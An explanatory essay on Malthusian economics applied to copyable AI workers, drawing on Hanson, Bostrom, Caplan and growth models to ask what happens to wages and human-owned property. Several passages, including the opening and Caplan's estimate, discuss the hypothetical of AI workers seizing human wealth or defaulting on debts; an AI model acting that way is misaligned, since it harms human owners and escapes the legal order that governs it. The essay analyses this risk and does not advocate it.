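# Malthusian growth of AI populations and the security of human wealth

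## Copyable workers, subsistence and the question of human property

Anyone with the hardware and the files can run another copy of an AI system. If AI systems learn to do most of the work people now do, the size of the workforce will depend on how many computers factories can build, and hardly at all on how many children people have. Some economists expect competition to multiply such workers until each one earns only what it costs to run. Few people could then live on wages, but those who own land, shares or computing hardware might live very well on the income from them. The result would be a small class of human owners and an enormous number of AI workers who own almost nothing, and it is far from clear that these workers would keep respecting the owners' property.

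The reasoning behind this prediction comes from Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist who published his *Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798.

### Malthus's model

Malthus was thinking about farming societies. When families earn more than they need to survive, they have more children and more of those children live, so the population grows. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds a little less to the harvest than the one before, and income per head falls until births only just replace deaths. A better plough therefore raises living standards for some decades, but eventually the population is larger and as poor as it was before.

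The economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, write the first half of this in one line for pre-industrial England:

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production depends on land. If α is one half, a value chosen for easy arithmetic, doubling the workforce cuts the wage by about 29 per cent.

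Malthus also argued that L keeps rising as long as W exceeds the subsistence level, s. Growth stops when the two are equal, at a workforce of L = Z · [(1 − α) · A / s]^(1/α). If an invention doubles A, the wage eventually returns to s, and with α at one half the population is four times as large. More land likewise increases the population without raising the long-run wage.

Land in this model is a *fixed factor*, an input whose supply investment cannot increase. *Rent* is income that the owner of a fixed factor or other scarce asset receives because the asset is scarce, such as the extra that a farmer pays for a field next to the market town. A *rentier* lives on income from property and does not work, as a landlord with enough tenants can. If landowners compete for tenants, they collect the share α of the economy's output, so when the population quadruples at an unchanged wage, total rent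 also quadruples.

Pre-industrial evidence fits the model fairly well. Ashraf and Galor's *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) compared countries with better and worse land and technology, and found that these advantages had produced denser populations but not significantly richer ones. In something close to a natural experiment, repeated plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. Bouscasse and colleagues show that by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels.

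### Why industrial economies escaped

After that, the English data no longer follow the old curve. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 per cent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5 per cent per decade from 1810 to 1860. These rates are very low by modern standards, and rapid population growth could still offset the gains, which is how they explain why real wages stagnated in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

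Wages eventually rose partly because of steam power and partly because people reproduce slowly. Once coal supplied the energy, production depended less on land, so α in the equation shrank and adding workers lowered wages by less. A doubling of real incomes raised English population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and after a plague the country needed more than a century to make up half of the loss. When population responds this slowly, even modest progress can keep wages well above subsistence for generations.

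Population's response to rising income later reversed. Galor and Weil (1998), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, describe a path through three phases. In the Malthusian phase, population rises with income and absorbs all of the gains. In the next phase, population growth still absorbs much of the extra output, but income per head rises slowly. The path ends in the demographic transition, when families have fewer children as they grow richer. *East Africa in the Malthusian Trap?* (2015) gives the general condition for escaping the trap, which is that output must keep growing faster than population.

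Biology also limits how fast human populations can grow. The Hutterites, a North American religious community, averaged nine children per family for a century. If every child survived and did the same, the population would double roughly every thirteen years, so an economy growing at 6 per cent a year would still grow faster. *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), concludes that once economic growth exceeds the fastest rate at which humans can have babies, wealth per head has to rise, at least until raw materials or new ideas run short.

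Humans escaped the Malthusian trap because the economy grew faster than the population. That escape did not refute Malthus's logic for a population that can grow as fast as the economy.

### What copying changes

Hanson's essay is about such a population. He imagined that engineers learn to scan a particular person's brain and run a model of it on a computer, and that the model behaves as that person would. He called the model an upload; the usual word now is *em*, short for emulation, from his later book *The Age of Em*. An em of a contract lawyer knows contract law as soon as it starts running.

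Humans take about two decades to raise and train, but a copy of an em needs neither childhood nor schooling. Hanson therefore argued that the em population could grow as fast as factories turned out hardware, provided someone paid for it. In his example, someone offers to finance a copy of that same lawyer. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan out of its fees. Such deals are attractive while fees are high, but each one adds a lawyer to the market and pushes fees down a little. The process stops near the lowest wage that any one capable lawyer will accept. A handful of willing lawyers is enough to bring fees down this far, as long as they cannot agree among themselves to keep the price up, and a large fraction of the profession may end up as copies of a single person.

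The wage can fall no lower than the *subsistence cost*, the least income that keeps one copy running. This covers hardware, energy, cooling, space and upkeep, and might come to ten dollars a day. The *surplus* is whatever the copy produces beyond that, so a copy that produces twelve dollars' worth of work a day has a surplus of two dollars. The population reaches the *Malthusian limit* when it has grown so large that income per worker equals the subsistence cost.

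In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any others, so most of the extra pay for being clever disappears. This assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they do not organise to avoid competing with each other. Bryan Caplan, who quotes the passage in his 2016 review for Econlib, thinks the Malthusian model has been a "colossal failure" for biological humans and works well only for minds that can be copied like software.

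The first assumption looks different for current AI systems, because the company that owns a model decides how many copies to run. The company gains from another copy whenever that copy earns more than it costs. The second assumption still applies. A company without rivals could limit the number of copies to keep its prices up, so the argument depends on competition between sellers. Ems and AI models are both *copyable workers*, which here means minds that their owners, or the minds themselves, can duplicate with all their skills for little more than the cost of the hardware.

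In 1798 Malthus set the floor on wages at what a person needs to eat, but the floor for a copyable worker is the price of computing, which can fall below the cost of feeding a person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a 2025 estimate by a research group that tracks AI, puts the cost of an hour's worth of debugging at $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The gap has been widening. A September 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If wages in some trade fall to the cost of running a copy, a human in that trade will probably not be able to live on them.

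AI populations could also grow faster than human ones. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, doubling every six months, compared with every thirteen years for the Hutterite population. Investors paid for that growth and may not do so indefinitely, so it is better treated as a sign of how fast computing power can grow than as a forecast. An AI population could also start large, because training happens once and needs a great deal of hardware. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects that the machines used to train a very capable model could afterwards run millions of instances of it.

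Epoch AI estimated how many AI workers existing hardware could support. It divided GPT-5's estimated output, about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, by the number of tokens that would match one person's working day. Basing that number on human thinking speed gives about 80 million workers, while basing it on the tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks of known length gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model could do at all, and 7 million is a small number compared with a world workforce in the billions.

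Running many copies of an AI model at once is already ordinary practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, for every workday of human labour. None of those agents legally owns property, and what they produce belongs to the company.

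An AI would need legal personhood or something like it to own property, and that is still mostly at the proposal stage. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) presents a paper on the risk that, because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner could split a business among many of them, each with too little capital to pay for the harm it causes. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that personhood for today's leading systems would be unjustified and disastrous. A bill in Ohio would forbid AI systems to own property (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*), but in April 2026 it was still before a committee (Ohio House, *House Bill 469*).

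### Wages, property income and the security of property

Wages can fall to subsistence without people becoming poor, and people can become poor without losing everything they have. These are separate predictions, though it is easy to assume that each leads to the next.

A wage is what an hour of work earns, whether a human or an AI copy does it. Evidence about wages comes from formal growth models, long wage histories such as England's, and the cost of running an AI on tasks that people also do.

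The income of human owners can rise even as wages fall. In Malthus's model, the population growth that holds wages at subsistence also raises rents. Hanson expected the same with ems: wages fall, total wealth rises, and a person whose savings include shares in the firms that lend to ems could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". But before such a transition most wealth consists of people's ability to work, which then loses its value, so someone with only a salary would fare much worse than someone with a diversified portfolio. Models of rent and ownership and the arithmetic of compound growth help in judging what would happen to owners' income. So do physical estimates of the energy and matter beyond Earth, because those quantities affect how long the fixed factors stay scarce.

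Owners may also lose their wealth to *expropriation*, the taking of property without the owner's consent or full payment, by force, by law or by tax. A growth model that assumes property rights are secure cannot estimate this risk, however large the rents it predicts. Hanson addressed the danger separately, in a political argument. He wrote that most groups that could seize power never try, because they live and trade among the people they would have to rob, whereas slaves and sharply segregated classes have rebelled. *East Africa in the Malthusian Trap?* is less reassuring about poverty itself, and traces many of the bloody upheavals of pre-industrial societies to the Malthusian trap.

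No society has yet had a majority of copyable workers, so all the evidence about what would happen to human property in one is indirect. It includes theories about which dispositions survive when minds multiply by copying, experiments with current AI agents, the political economy of redistribution, the history of poor majorities under rich owners, and arguments about why anyone upholds a legal order.

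Hanson suggested that governments could tax ems and their copies and give the money to the humans who lost their wages. He added in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

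## What scenario studies predict for humans

The earliest detailed forecasts of an economy of copyable workers come from scenario studies. In such a study, a researcher assumes that some technology exists and is cheap, then uses ordinary economics and other social science to work out what sort of society would result. Hanson did this in his 1994 essay and, at much greater length, in a 2016 book. He assumed that engineers can emulate a brain but do not understand it well enough to redesign it. They can do little more with the emulation, or "em", than switch it on or off, copy it, erase it, or change its speed. Because an em still behaves like a person, he could apply what economists already know about human workers.

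In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson explained that supply-and-demand analysis assumes many buyers and sellers, little regulation and nobody in charge. He was describing what would probably happen if people did very little to prevent it, and he told his audience that they did not have to like it.

### Copying in the 1994 essay

The essay's main example is a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied as long as the copies' lives would be worth living. To isolate the effect of copying, Hanson assumed that she is indifferent to whether there are more people like her. She keeps her paintings, her spouse and her job, and the copy starts with none of them.

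Suppose contract lawyers earn $400 a day, a copy costs $10 a day to run, and a lawyer deciding whether to be copied thinks her copy would need another $20 a day for its life to be worth living. That leaves up to $370 a day for an investor who pays to set the copy up. Fees fall as copies enter the market, but at $100 a day an investor can still collect $70, so copying continues until fees approach $30. The lawyer's minimum will be a little lower if she enjoys the company of her copies, or a little higher if she dislikes competing with them, but the process is the same.

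A lawyer who will not work for less than $200 loses her clients to copies of someone who charges less. The number of lawyers rises, but most of the original lawyers lose their work.

Investors will also pay for copies to learn trades that no em has learned, if the wage is high enough to cover the cost of training as well as the em's minimum. Hanson expected some delays. Early ems would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A large family of near-identical minds might do badly in creative work, and new workers learn most of a job by watching colleagues. Some families might also limit the number of their copies to recover the cost of training, much as software companies charge more than the cost of supplying one more user.

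The population of ems (brain emulations) stops growing when no capable em thinks another copy of itself is worth making at the going wage. If enough ems will accept almost any wage, growth stops only when wages reach subsistence, the level at which a worker who spent any less would become too unproductive to earn even that smaller amount. Hanson expected wages to drift towards subsistence because the ems most willing to work for low wages would make the most copies.

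Hanson claimed that total wealth still rises, counting as wealth the market value of everything that produces income, including land, company shares and the ability of humans and ems to work. He mostly asserted the increase rather than deriving it, but the reasoning is fairly standard. Clients save the fees that the old lawyers lose, and each new copy produces more than it costs, since otherwise nobody would have financed it.

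A larger total could let everyone gain, but does not guarantee it. In Hanson's favourable case, most humans hold a similar mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to ems, and a large part of em wages goes to repaying the loans. Such large repayments require strong competition among ems and a legal system that lets lenders collect. A lender might, for instance, refuse any em whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a family of copies at once. If ems could easily avoid repaying their debts, humans would lose much of their income in this example.

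### The economy of *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016) extended the argument to a whole society in *The Age of Em*. He estimated that scanning about 1,000 people and finding about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds would be enough to bring almost all wages to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. An em that costs $10 a day to run would then earn at most about $40. Most wages would go to the thousand most productive *copy clans*, each consisting of all the copies descended from one original mind. These ems might work twelve hours of each subjective day, though in luxurious-looking virtual surroundings that cost very little.

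A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human. At that speed, two ems more than about 15 kilometres apart would notice a delay in conversation, which is one reason Hanson expected them to crowd into a few huge, dense cities, with cooling pipes filling roughly half the volume. This would leave the rest of the Earth for humans, "at least for a while", he told Klein (2016) in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*.

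The scenario's most disputed number is its doubling time. Hanson estimated that the economy would double its output about every month. He also estimated that today's factories can produce machinery equivalent to their own in one to three months. More machines are of limited use without more people to work with them, but once factories can also make workers, the economy can grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves.

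Hanson also used past growth rates as a guide. In his talk, he said the economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson called this a weak clue, since the trend rests on only two jumps. He expected the em era to last only a year or two in human time, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years, and he did not claim to know what would follow.

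Humans could no longer earn wages in this world. But they would start out owning everything the em economy grew from, such as land, shares and patents, and could live on the returns as retired people do today. Hanson expected total human wealth to rise fast even as the human share of all wealth fell. Wages would make up a larger share of world income because there would be so many workers, even though each earned very little.

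### Humans who own nothing

Many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson said in his talk that unless they have insurance or some arrangement for sharing, they "will be out of money and starve". Some past societies made such arrangements and others did not, and he guessed that the future would be similarly mixed.

If the economy doubled every month, a very small amount of property would separate comfort from destitution. A $1,000 fund that kept pace with the economy would be worth about $4 million after a year. A person with no savings would have no share in that growth.

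Hanson's remedies are mostly ways to turn future wages into property before those wages disappear. In 1994 he suggested that people sell fractions of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds, and he criticised tax laws that encourage families to put most of their savings into a house. If voters demanded more, he preferred his proposed tax on ems to a ban. The economy would grow more slowly with the tax, but still faster than it would without ems. He admitted that politicians often miss deals that could benefit everyone, partly because it is hard to identify the losers.

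Hanson later described a kind of insurance against losing jobs to automation. It would split the shares of an ordinary investment fund into two claims. Workers would buy the claim that pays out if automation suddenly takes most jobs, for example if labour force participation drops from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within a decade. Investors would buy the claim that pays out if this does not happen by a certain date. Because the assets are set aside in advance, the fund could pay every worker in the same year, which an ordinary insurer could hardly do. Hanson put the cost at around $300 a year for a worker with a 1 per cent annual risk of losing a $30,000 job. That buys one year's wages, so it would support a worker for long only if the fund grew quickly after the event.

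People with no spare income cannot buy much insurance, so a public endowment may be more realistic for them. *Superintelligence 17*, a post from an online reading group, includes a proposal that the government buy every citizen a diversified portfolio at eighteen, with a temporary ban on selling it. A country would have to act early whichever method it chose. Hanson told Klein that the whole change could happen within five years of the first ems, so he advised people to have assets or insurance ready without waiting for clear signs.

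### Bostrom's poor rentiers

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a *multipolar* world, in which no single agent takes control after advanced AI arrives. According to the reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 17*, he assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, under light regulation and with strong protection of property. Human wages then fall to about the price of the substitutes, which may be too little for a human to live on. Capital, including the AIs, earns all the income, and the humans who own it become very rich. A small fraction of that wealth, given through charity or redistribution, could support everyone else.

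So far, Bostrom's scenario is close to Hanson's, apart from the accounting. Hanson's ems receive wages and spend them on hardware, whereas Bostrom treats AI workers as part of capital, so their earnings count as income for their owners.

Bostrom is more pessimistic about the later period. If every new person or AI receives resources from a common pool, the lineages that reproduce fastest claim the most, and the population grows until resources are scarce again. This matters for the proposals above because a fixed endowment for every newcomer would finance the population growth that eventually makes the endowment small. He notes that society could instead require parents to provide for their own offspring.

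The post *Superintelligence 18* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that biological humans might end up as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". They would live in a world with anti-ageing medicine and superintelligent machines, but most might be unable to afford such things.

According to that post, this is not very likely. Humans should do well if they have some investments, do not lose too much to theft or clever manipulation, and do not multiply enormously. It also rates these risks as fairly small. That seems right for population over Hanson's year or two, since no human population could grow fast enough to matter. It is less clear over many generations, because economic growth might slow down a great deal, and a family fortune divided among ever more descendants would then shrink per head. The same family could therefore be rich at first, like Hanson's retirees, and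 poor later, like Bostrom's.

### Disputes with the reviewers

In his review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized". He argued that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, even if they never ran a company. In his view, ems would dominate humans no more than employees dominate shareholders. In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson said that he had chosen the word for audiences who dislike the idea of humans no longer being central. He agreed that humans could "for a while" own most of the em world and decide how to spend its spare resources.

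They therefore agree about ownership at the start. The book gives less detail about what happens to it afterwards. In another post for Econlib, Caplan estimated that only about 2 per cent of the book is about biological humans. Hanson defended this by saying that very little happens to humans during the em era. Caplan found this bizarre, and in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* he asked how happy these suddenly wealthy people would be, how their politics would change and how many children they would have. Bostrom's forecast depends partly on the answer to the question about children.

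Caplan also rejected the monthly doubling time. He argued that zoning rules, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow an em economy, and said he would be amazed if it even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson answered that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation able to remove the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan was not persuaded, because an economy that keeps doubling every month would run into new bottlenecks faster and faster.

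This disagreement matters greatly for people with small savings. If growth only doubled, the $1,000 fund would be worth about $1,100 after a year, which is too little to retire on. Only people who were already wealthy, or whom governments chose to support, could then retire comfortably.

Caplan's most worrying objection is that ems might seize human wealth. Ems live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of doing this, he put the chance at around 40 per cent per human year. The 40 per cent figure requires about a hundred em generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be forty, which lowers the risk to about 18 per cent in one year and 33 per cent over two. These risks are still alarming, but they all depend on the 0.5 per cent figure, which Caplan picked as an illustration.

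Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", based on ems sharing legal and financial institutions with humans, and was not telling people not to worry. Caplan asked again whether his calculation was wrong, and if so, why. Hanson's later summary of their debate, *Caplan Debate Status*, does not mention the calculation. Caplan himself does not expect a revolt, since he thinks people would choose the most docile minds to copy.

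Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, agreed in *Book Review: Age of Em* that humans would become fantastically rich, but feared that the economy would eventually run without them. He imagined an electric-car battery company that replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. In time, its shareholders are automated banks and its customers are other automated companies. Each replacement increases profit, but the economy ends up growing very efficiently without benefiting anyone.

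In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson argued that breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships help people work well, so competition would not remove them all from ems' lives. He again declined to give long-term assurances, and he said little about the human shareholders. Alexander's story about the shareholders also has a gap, because an investor who hires software to manage her shares still owns them. She drops out of the economy only if she spends the capital, earns lower returns than everyone else for a long time, or loses her property by force or fraud.

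### How far a scenario can be trusted

In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg pointed out that detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to be true, because each added claim could be wrong. Hanson himself gave his exact scenario a chance of much less than one in a thousand, but thought his analysis would be useful in at least 30 per cent of futures in which his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent of all futures.

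The record of such forecasts is poor. Hanson cited as a success the engineer John Watkins's 1900 predictions about life a century later, but Alexander judged only eight of the 28 even somewhat correct. At Hanson's request, Caplan checked five random pages of *The Age of Em* and called them 80 per cent wrong. Hanson counted 63 per cent wrong from Caplan's list, and attributed half of those errors to Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots.

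Sandberg suggested looking for the smallest change in the assumptions that would overturn the result. For human owners, two candidates are how widely people hold assets when wages collapse and whether ems keep respecting those holdings. Hanson's supply and demand analysis doesn't settle either question. He also left out most of the transition because he thought people are harder to predict while anxious and unsure where things are going. But the transition is when humans would lose their wages, sell whatever they had and turn to their governments for help, so much property could change hands before his scenario begins.

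Hanson expected ems to arrive before designed AI because AI researchers told him that their fields had covered only 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human abilities in twenty years, which implied a wait of two to four centuries. Alexander objected that researchers in large surveys expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, and that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. The first aeroplanes, for example, did not flap their wings. Designed AI has come first, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

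The host of The Jim Rutt Show put a similar case to Hanson, arguing that designed minds need not share human limits such as a working memory of about seven items, and that investors can profit from each partial advance toward them, whereas an incomplete em is worth little. Hanson replied that his scenario would still apply to whatever tasks ems did best, but this does not help much if there are no ems.

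Hanson's argument about wages applies to designed AI better than most of the book does. It assumes workers that are cheap to copy and able to do the job. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson wrote that low wages and fast growth hardly depend on how "robot-like" ems are, at least within the usual range of human personalities. Designed AI may well fall outside that range, but Sandberg thought the economic arguments fairly robust whether the workers are ems or AI. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson advised readers to diversify their assets or, failing that, to save more, the same advice he gave for ems, in case AI arrived first.

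Human jobs might last somewhat longer with designed AI than with ems. Hanson told Klein that ems are so similar to people that an em which is better at one job is probably better at nearly all of them, while machines that differ more from humans could leave people more tasks they excel at. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, goes further and expects smart machines always to complement people, with the rich employing others as coaches, companions and personal servants. The post responds that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see why anyone would pay the person more than the machine costs to run.

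Hanson's hopes for human property are harder to apply to designed AIs, which have no human life to remember. Every em begins as a human being with memories of a human life, and he expected ems to feel some gratitude towards the people they came from.

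## What growth models say about wages and rents

Hanson argued his scenarios mostly in words. Growth models put similar arguments into equations, which makes it easier to change one assumption at a time and check whether wages still fall. Nearly all of these models predict that full automation would raise output enormously and shrink the share of it that people earn as wages. A tiny share of an enormous output can still be a good income, and the models' predictions differ on how high wages would be.

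### Hanson's 2001 model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), tried to explain how machines could raise wages for two centuries and then lower them. A computer that does one job well makes other jobs more valuable. A better hotel booking system, for example, fills more rooms, so the hotel needs more cleaners, but it also replaces the clerk who took the bookings. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and wages rise with output. As they get cheaper, they take over more jobs, and eventually replacing workers can lower wages more than making the remaining jobs more valuable raises them.

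The simplest version of the model is:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A is general technology, L is labour, K is ordinary capital such as factories, and M is ordinary computers. Labour includes both people and any machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. At first such machines would cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds them. Once they pay for themselves, investors keep building them until the wage only just covers the yearly cost of owning one:

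wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of a machine worker

Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. The owner of a $100,000 machine worker then needs about $45,000 a year from it, and no employer will pay a human more than that for the same work. Two years later the machine costs $50,000 and the wage is $22,500. Human wages fall as fast as computer prices unless interest rates rise very rapidly.

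With numbers that Hanson considered conservative, growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. His figures imply that the workforce grows even faster, doubling about every ten months, so output per worker falls throughout the boom.

In a more realistic version of the model, people are much better than computers at some jobs and only slightly better at others, and computers take over the easiest jobs first. If the human advantage is three times as large in a fairly hard job as in a fairly easy one, and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, computers could go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years. Wages after that depend on the hardest jobs. If the human advantage in them has a limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, but if it has no limit, wages could keep rising.

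Hanson also considered services that customers want only from a human, perhaps for status. If these jobs earn 5 per cent of output, the economy still doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it.

The falling wage in the main version depends on Hanson's assumption that doubling all the labour and capital in the economy raises output by only about 70 per cent. He acknowledged that growth theorists often assume output would at least double. He also cited a very uncertain projection that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, which has not happened.

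### When wages fall and when they rise

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) reviews this and later models. It finds that full automation of production speeds up growth and pushes labour's share of output towards zero under almost any standard assumptions, but that wages may rise or fall. A lot depends on *returns to scale*, which describe what happens to output when the number of workers and machines doubles. Returns are constant if output also doubles, and decreasing if it less than doubles, perhaps because there is no more land or sunlight.

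In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell gives an example with constant returns, in which robots can do without people but still benefit a little from their help:

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

K is now all capital, including robots, L is human labour, and A and B measure how productive each of them is. If AK and BL both start at 1, output is 4 and total wages are 2. If robots multiply until AK is 10,000 while BL stays at 1, output is about 10,200 and total wages are 101. Workers then earn about fifty times as much as before, but their share of output has fallen from half to about 1 per cent.

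If robots are perfect replacements for people, the equation becomes Y = AK + BL. The wage then equals B, and adding robots doesn't change it. Trammell argues that people can still earn a decent wage for work a robot could do with a little electricity, because under constant returns the electricity has become very valuable too. The owner of the power plant gets a high price for it, and the worker is no worse off.

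The crowding most people have in mind requires decreasing returns. With Y = √(AK + BL), each new robot reduces the amount that every other robot and every person adds to output, so wages fall towards zero. If nothing else about technology changes, Trammell's results are as follows:

| Returns to scale | Robots still benefit from human help | Robots replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
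| Constant | Wages rise | Wages may rise or fall |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Wages can also fall under constant returns if investors stop buying the tools that people use. A delivery company might earn more by investing in a robot factory than by buying vans for its human drivers. The drivers then have fewer vans and produce less, even though no robot drives a van. Trammell and Korinek show that wages keep rising only if technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as robot technology, assuming a third of output in the jobs people still do goes to owners of equipment.

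### Land, copies and rent in numbers

A small example shows what decreasing returns do to workers and owners. Suppose production needs only land, T, and labour, L, and that labour includes both people and machines that do the same work equally well:

Y = T^a × L^(1−a)

Let a be 1/3. As in Malthus's model, land then earns the share a, here a third of output, and labour earns the rest.

On a hypothetical island, 1,000 people produce $300,000 worth of goods a day. They earn $200 each, and the landowners together earn $100,000 in rent. Then machine workers arrive and the workforce grows a thousandfold, to one million. Output rises 100-fold, because 1,000^(2/3) is 100, and reaches $30 million a day. Rent also rises 100-fold, to $10 million. The other $20 million goes to a million workers, so each earns $20, a tenth of the old wage.

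If a machine worker costs $10 a day to run, including its hardware, and brings in $20, investors will keep adding copies until the wage falls to $10, the subsistence cost. The wage falls with the cube root of the workforce, so cutting it to a twentieth of its starting level takes 20³, or 8,000, times the starting number of workers. The island then has 8 million workers and produces $120 million a day, of which $40 million is rent.

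Once the workforce had grown 512-fold, wages no longer covered the living costs of a person who needs $25 a day. The machines were still profitable at that point, so copying continued long afterward.

Landowners gain from this because each extra worker makes an acre more productive and nobody can make more land. Wages fall to $10 a day because anyone with that much to spend can make another worker. Someone with only a job has gone from $200 a day to $10. Someone who also started with a thousandth of the land had $300 a day and now gets $40,000 a day in rent, so the lost wages make little difference to them.

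Cheaper computing widens the gap between each worker's wage and total rent. If the cost of running a copy falls from $10 to $5, the workforce grows eightfold, each worker earns half as much, and total rent quadruples.

### The assumptions behind the Malthusian result

The island reaches the Malthusian limit because machines replace people almost perfectly, anyone can add copies at cost, and land limits production. Relaxing any of these assumptions can greatly change the outcome.

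Land earned a third of output in the example, far more than it earns today. Trammell and Korinek put the share of all natural resources below 5 per cent and see no clear upward trend. If a is 0.05, a thousandfold increase in the workforce raises output about 700-fold and lowers the wage by only 29 per cent. The workforce would have to grow by a factor of 10^20 to cut the wage to a tenth.

The formula keeps land's share of income constant, but that share might grow. If producers cannot easily replace a fixed input, its owners collect a growing share of income as everything else becomes plentiful. Trammell and Korinek do not expect a fixed input to become a hard limit in the foreseeable future, since humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Land is also still cheap in places. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel,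 2025) notes that the price of a median American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

But a very fast economy could use up this slack within a human lifetime. If energy use doubled every 18 months, as output does in Hanson's model, it would grow 5,000-fold in less than twenty years. Land and energy could then become scarce on Earth, though expansion into space might postpone this.

How easily machines must substitute for people before wages fall depends on land's share of output. Economists measure this ease by the *elasticity of substitution*. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2. In an economy where new technology only makes capital more productive, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that wages fall when the elasticity is greater than 1 divided by the share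 of output earned by land, the fixed factor. If land earns a third, an elasticity above 3 is enough. If it earns 5 per cent, the elasticity must be above 20, which is close to perfect substitution.

Current estimates are far from that. Albrecht reports in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, with similar results for the United States. But these estimates describe machines that still need people to run them, and full automation would remove that need. They are good evidence that wages are safe from this mechanism today, but only weak evidence about wages after full automation.

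Copying also has to be cheap, a condition that arguments about comparative advantage often overlook. Suppose an AI worker can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The person is relatively better at cooking, so both sides gain if the person cooks. But if anyone can run another AI worker for $1 an hour, a meal costs at most 10 cents to make, and the human cook earns at most 10 cents an hour. If hardware were so scarce that an hour of AI time cost $500, the cook could charge up to $50 for the same meal.

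In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), a person in the long run earns at most the value of the computing power that could do the same work, which may be a lot or very little. Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AI. If they did, some workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as they used to. He notes that this argument fails if production also requires land or another finite resource, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Combined wages and land rents would still rise, but this helps a worker only if she owns some of the land.

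### Barnett's estimates and the replies

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch AI in January 2025, Matthew Barnett guessed that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and about a 2 in 3 chance that this will happen within 100 years. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones.

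Barnett gives different reasons for different periods. In the next few decades, AI workers might multiply much faster than the factories, roads and railways they need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. Wages would then fall because the workers would have too little equipment. But AI could also speed up construction and research, and he thinks the resulting innovation could plausibly keep wages high for many years.

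He does not think innovation can keep wages up forever. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy limit growth, and wages fall towards the energy cost of running an AI as AI workers multiply.

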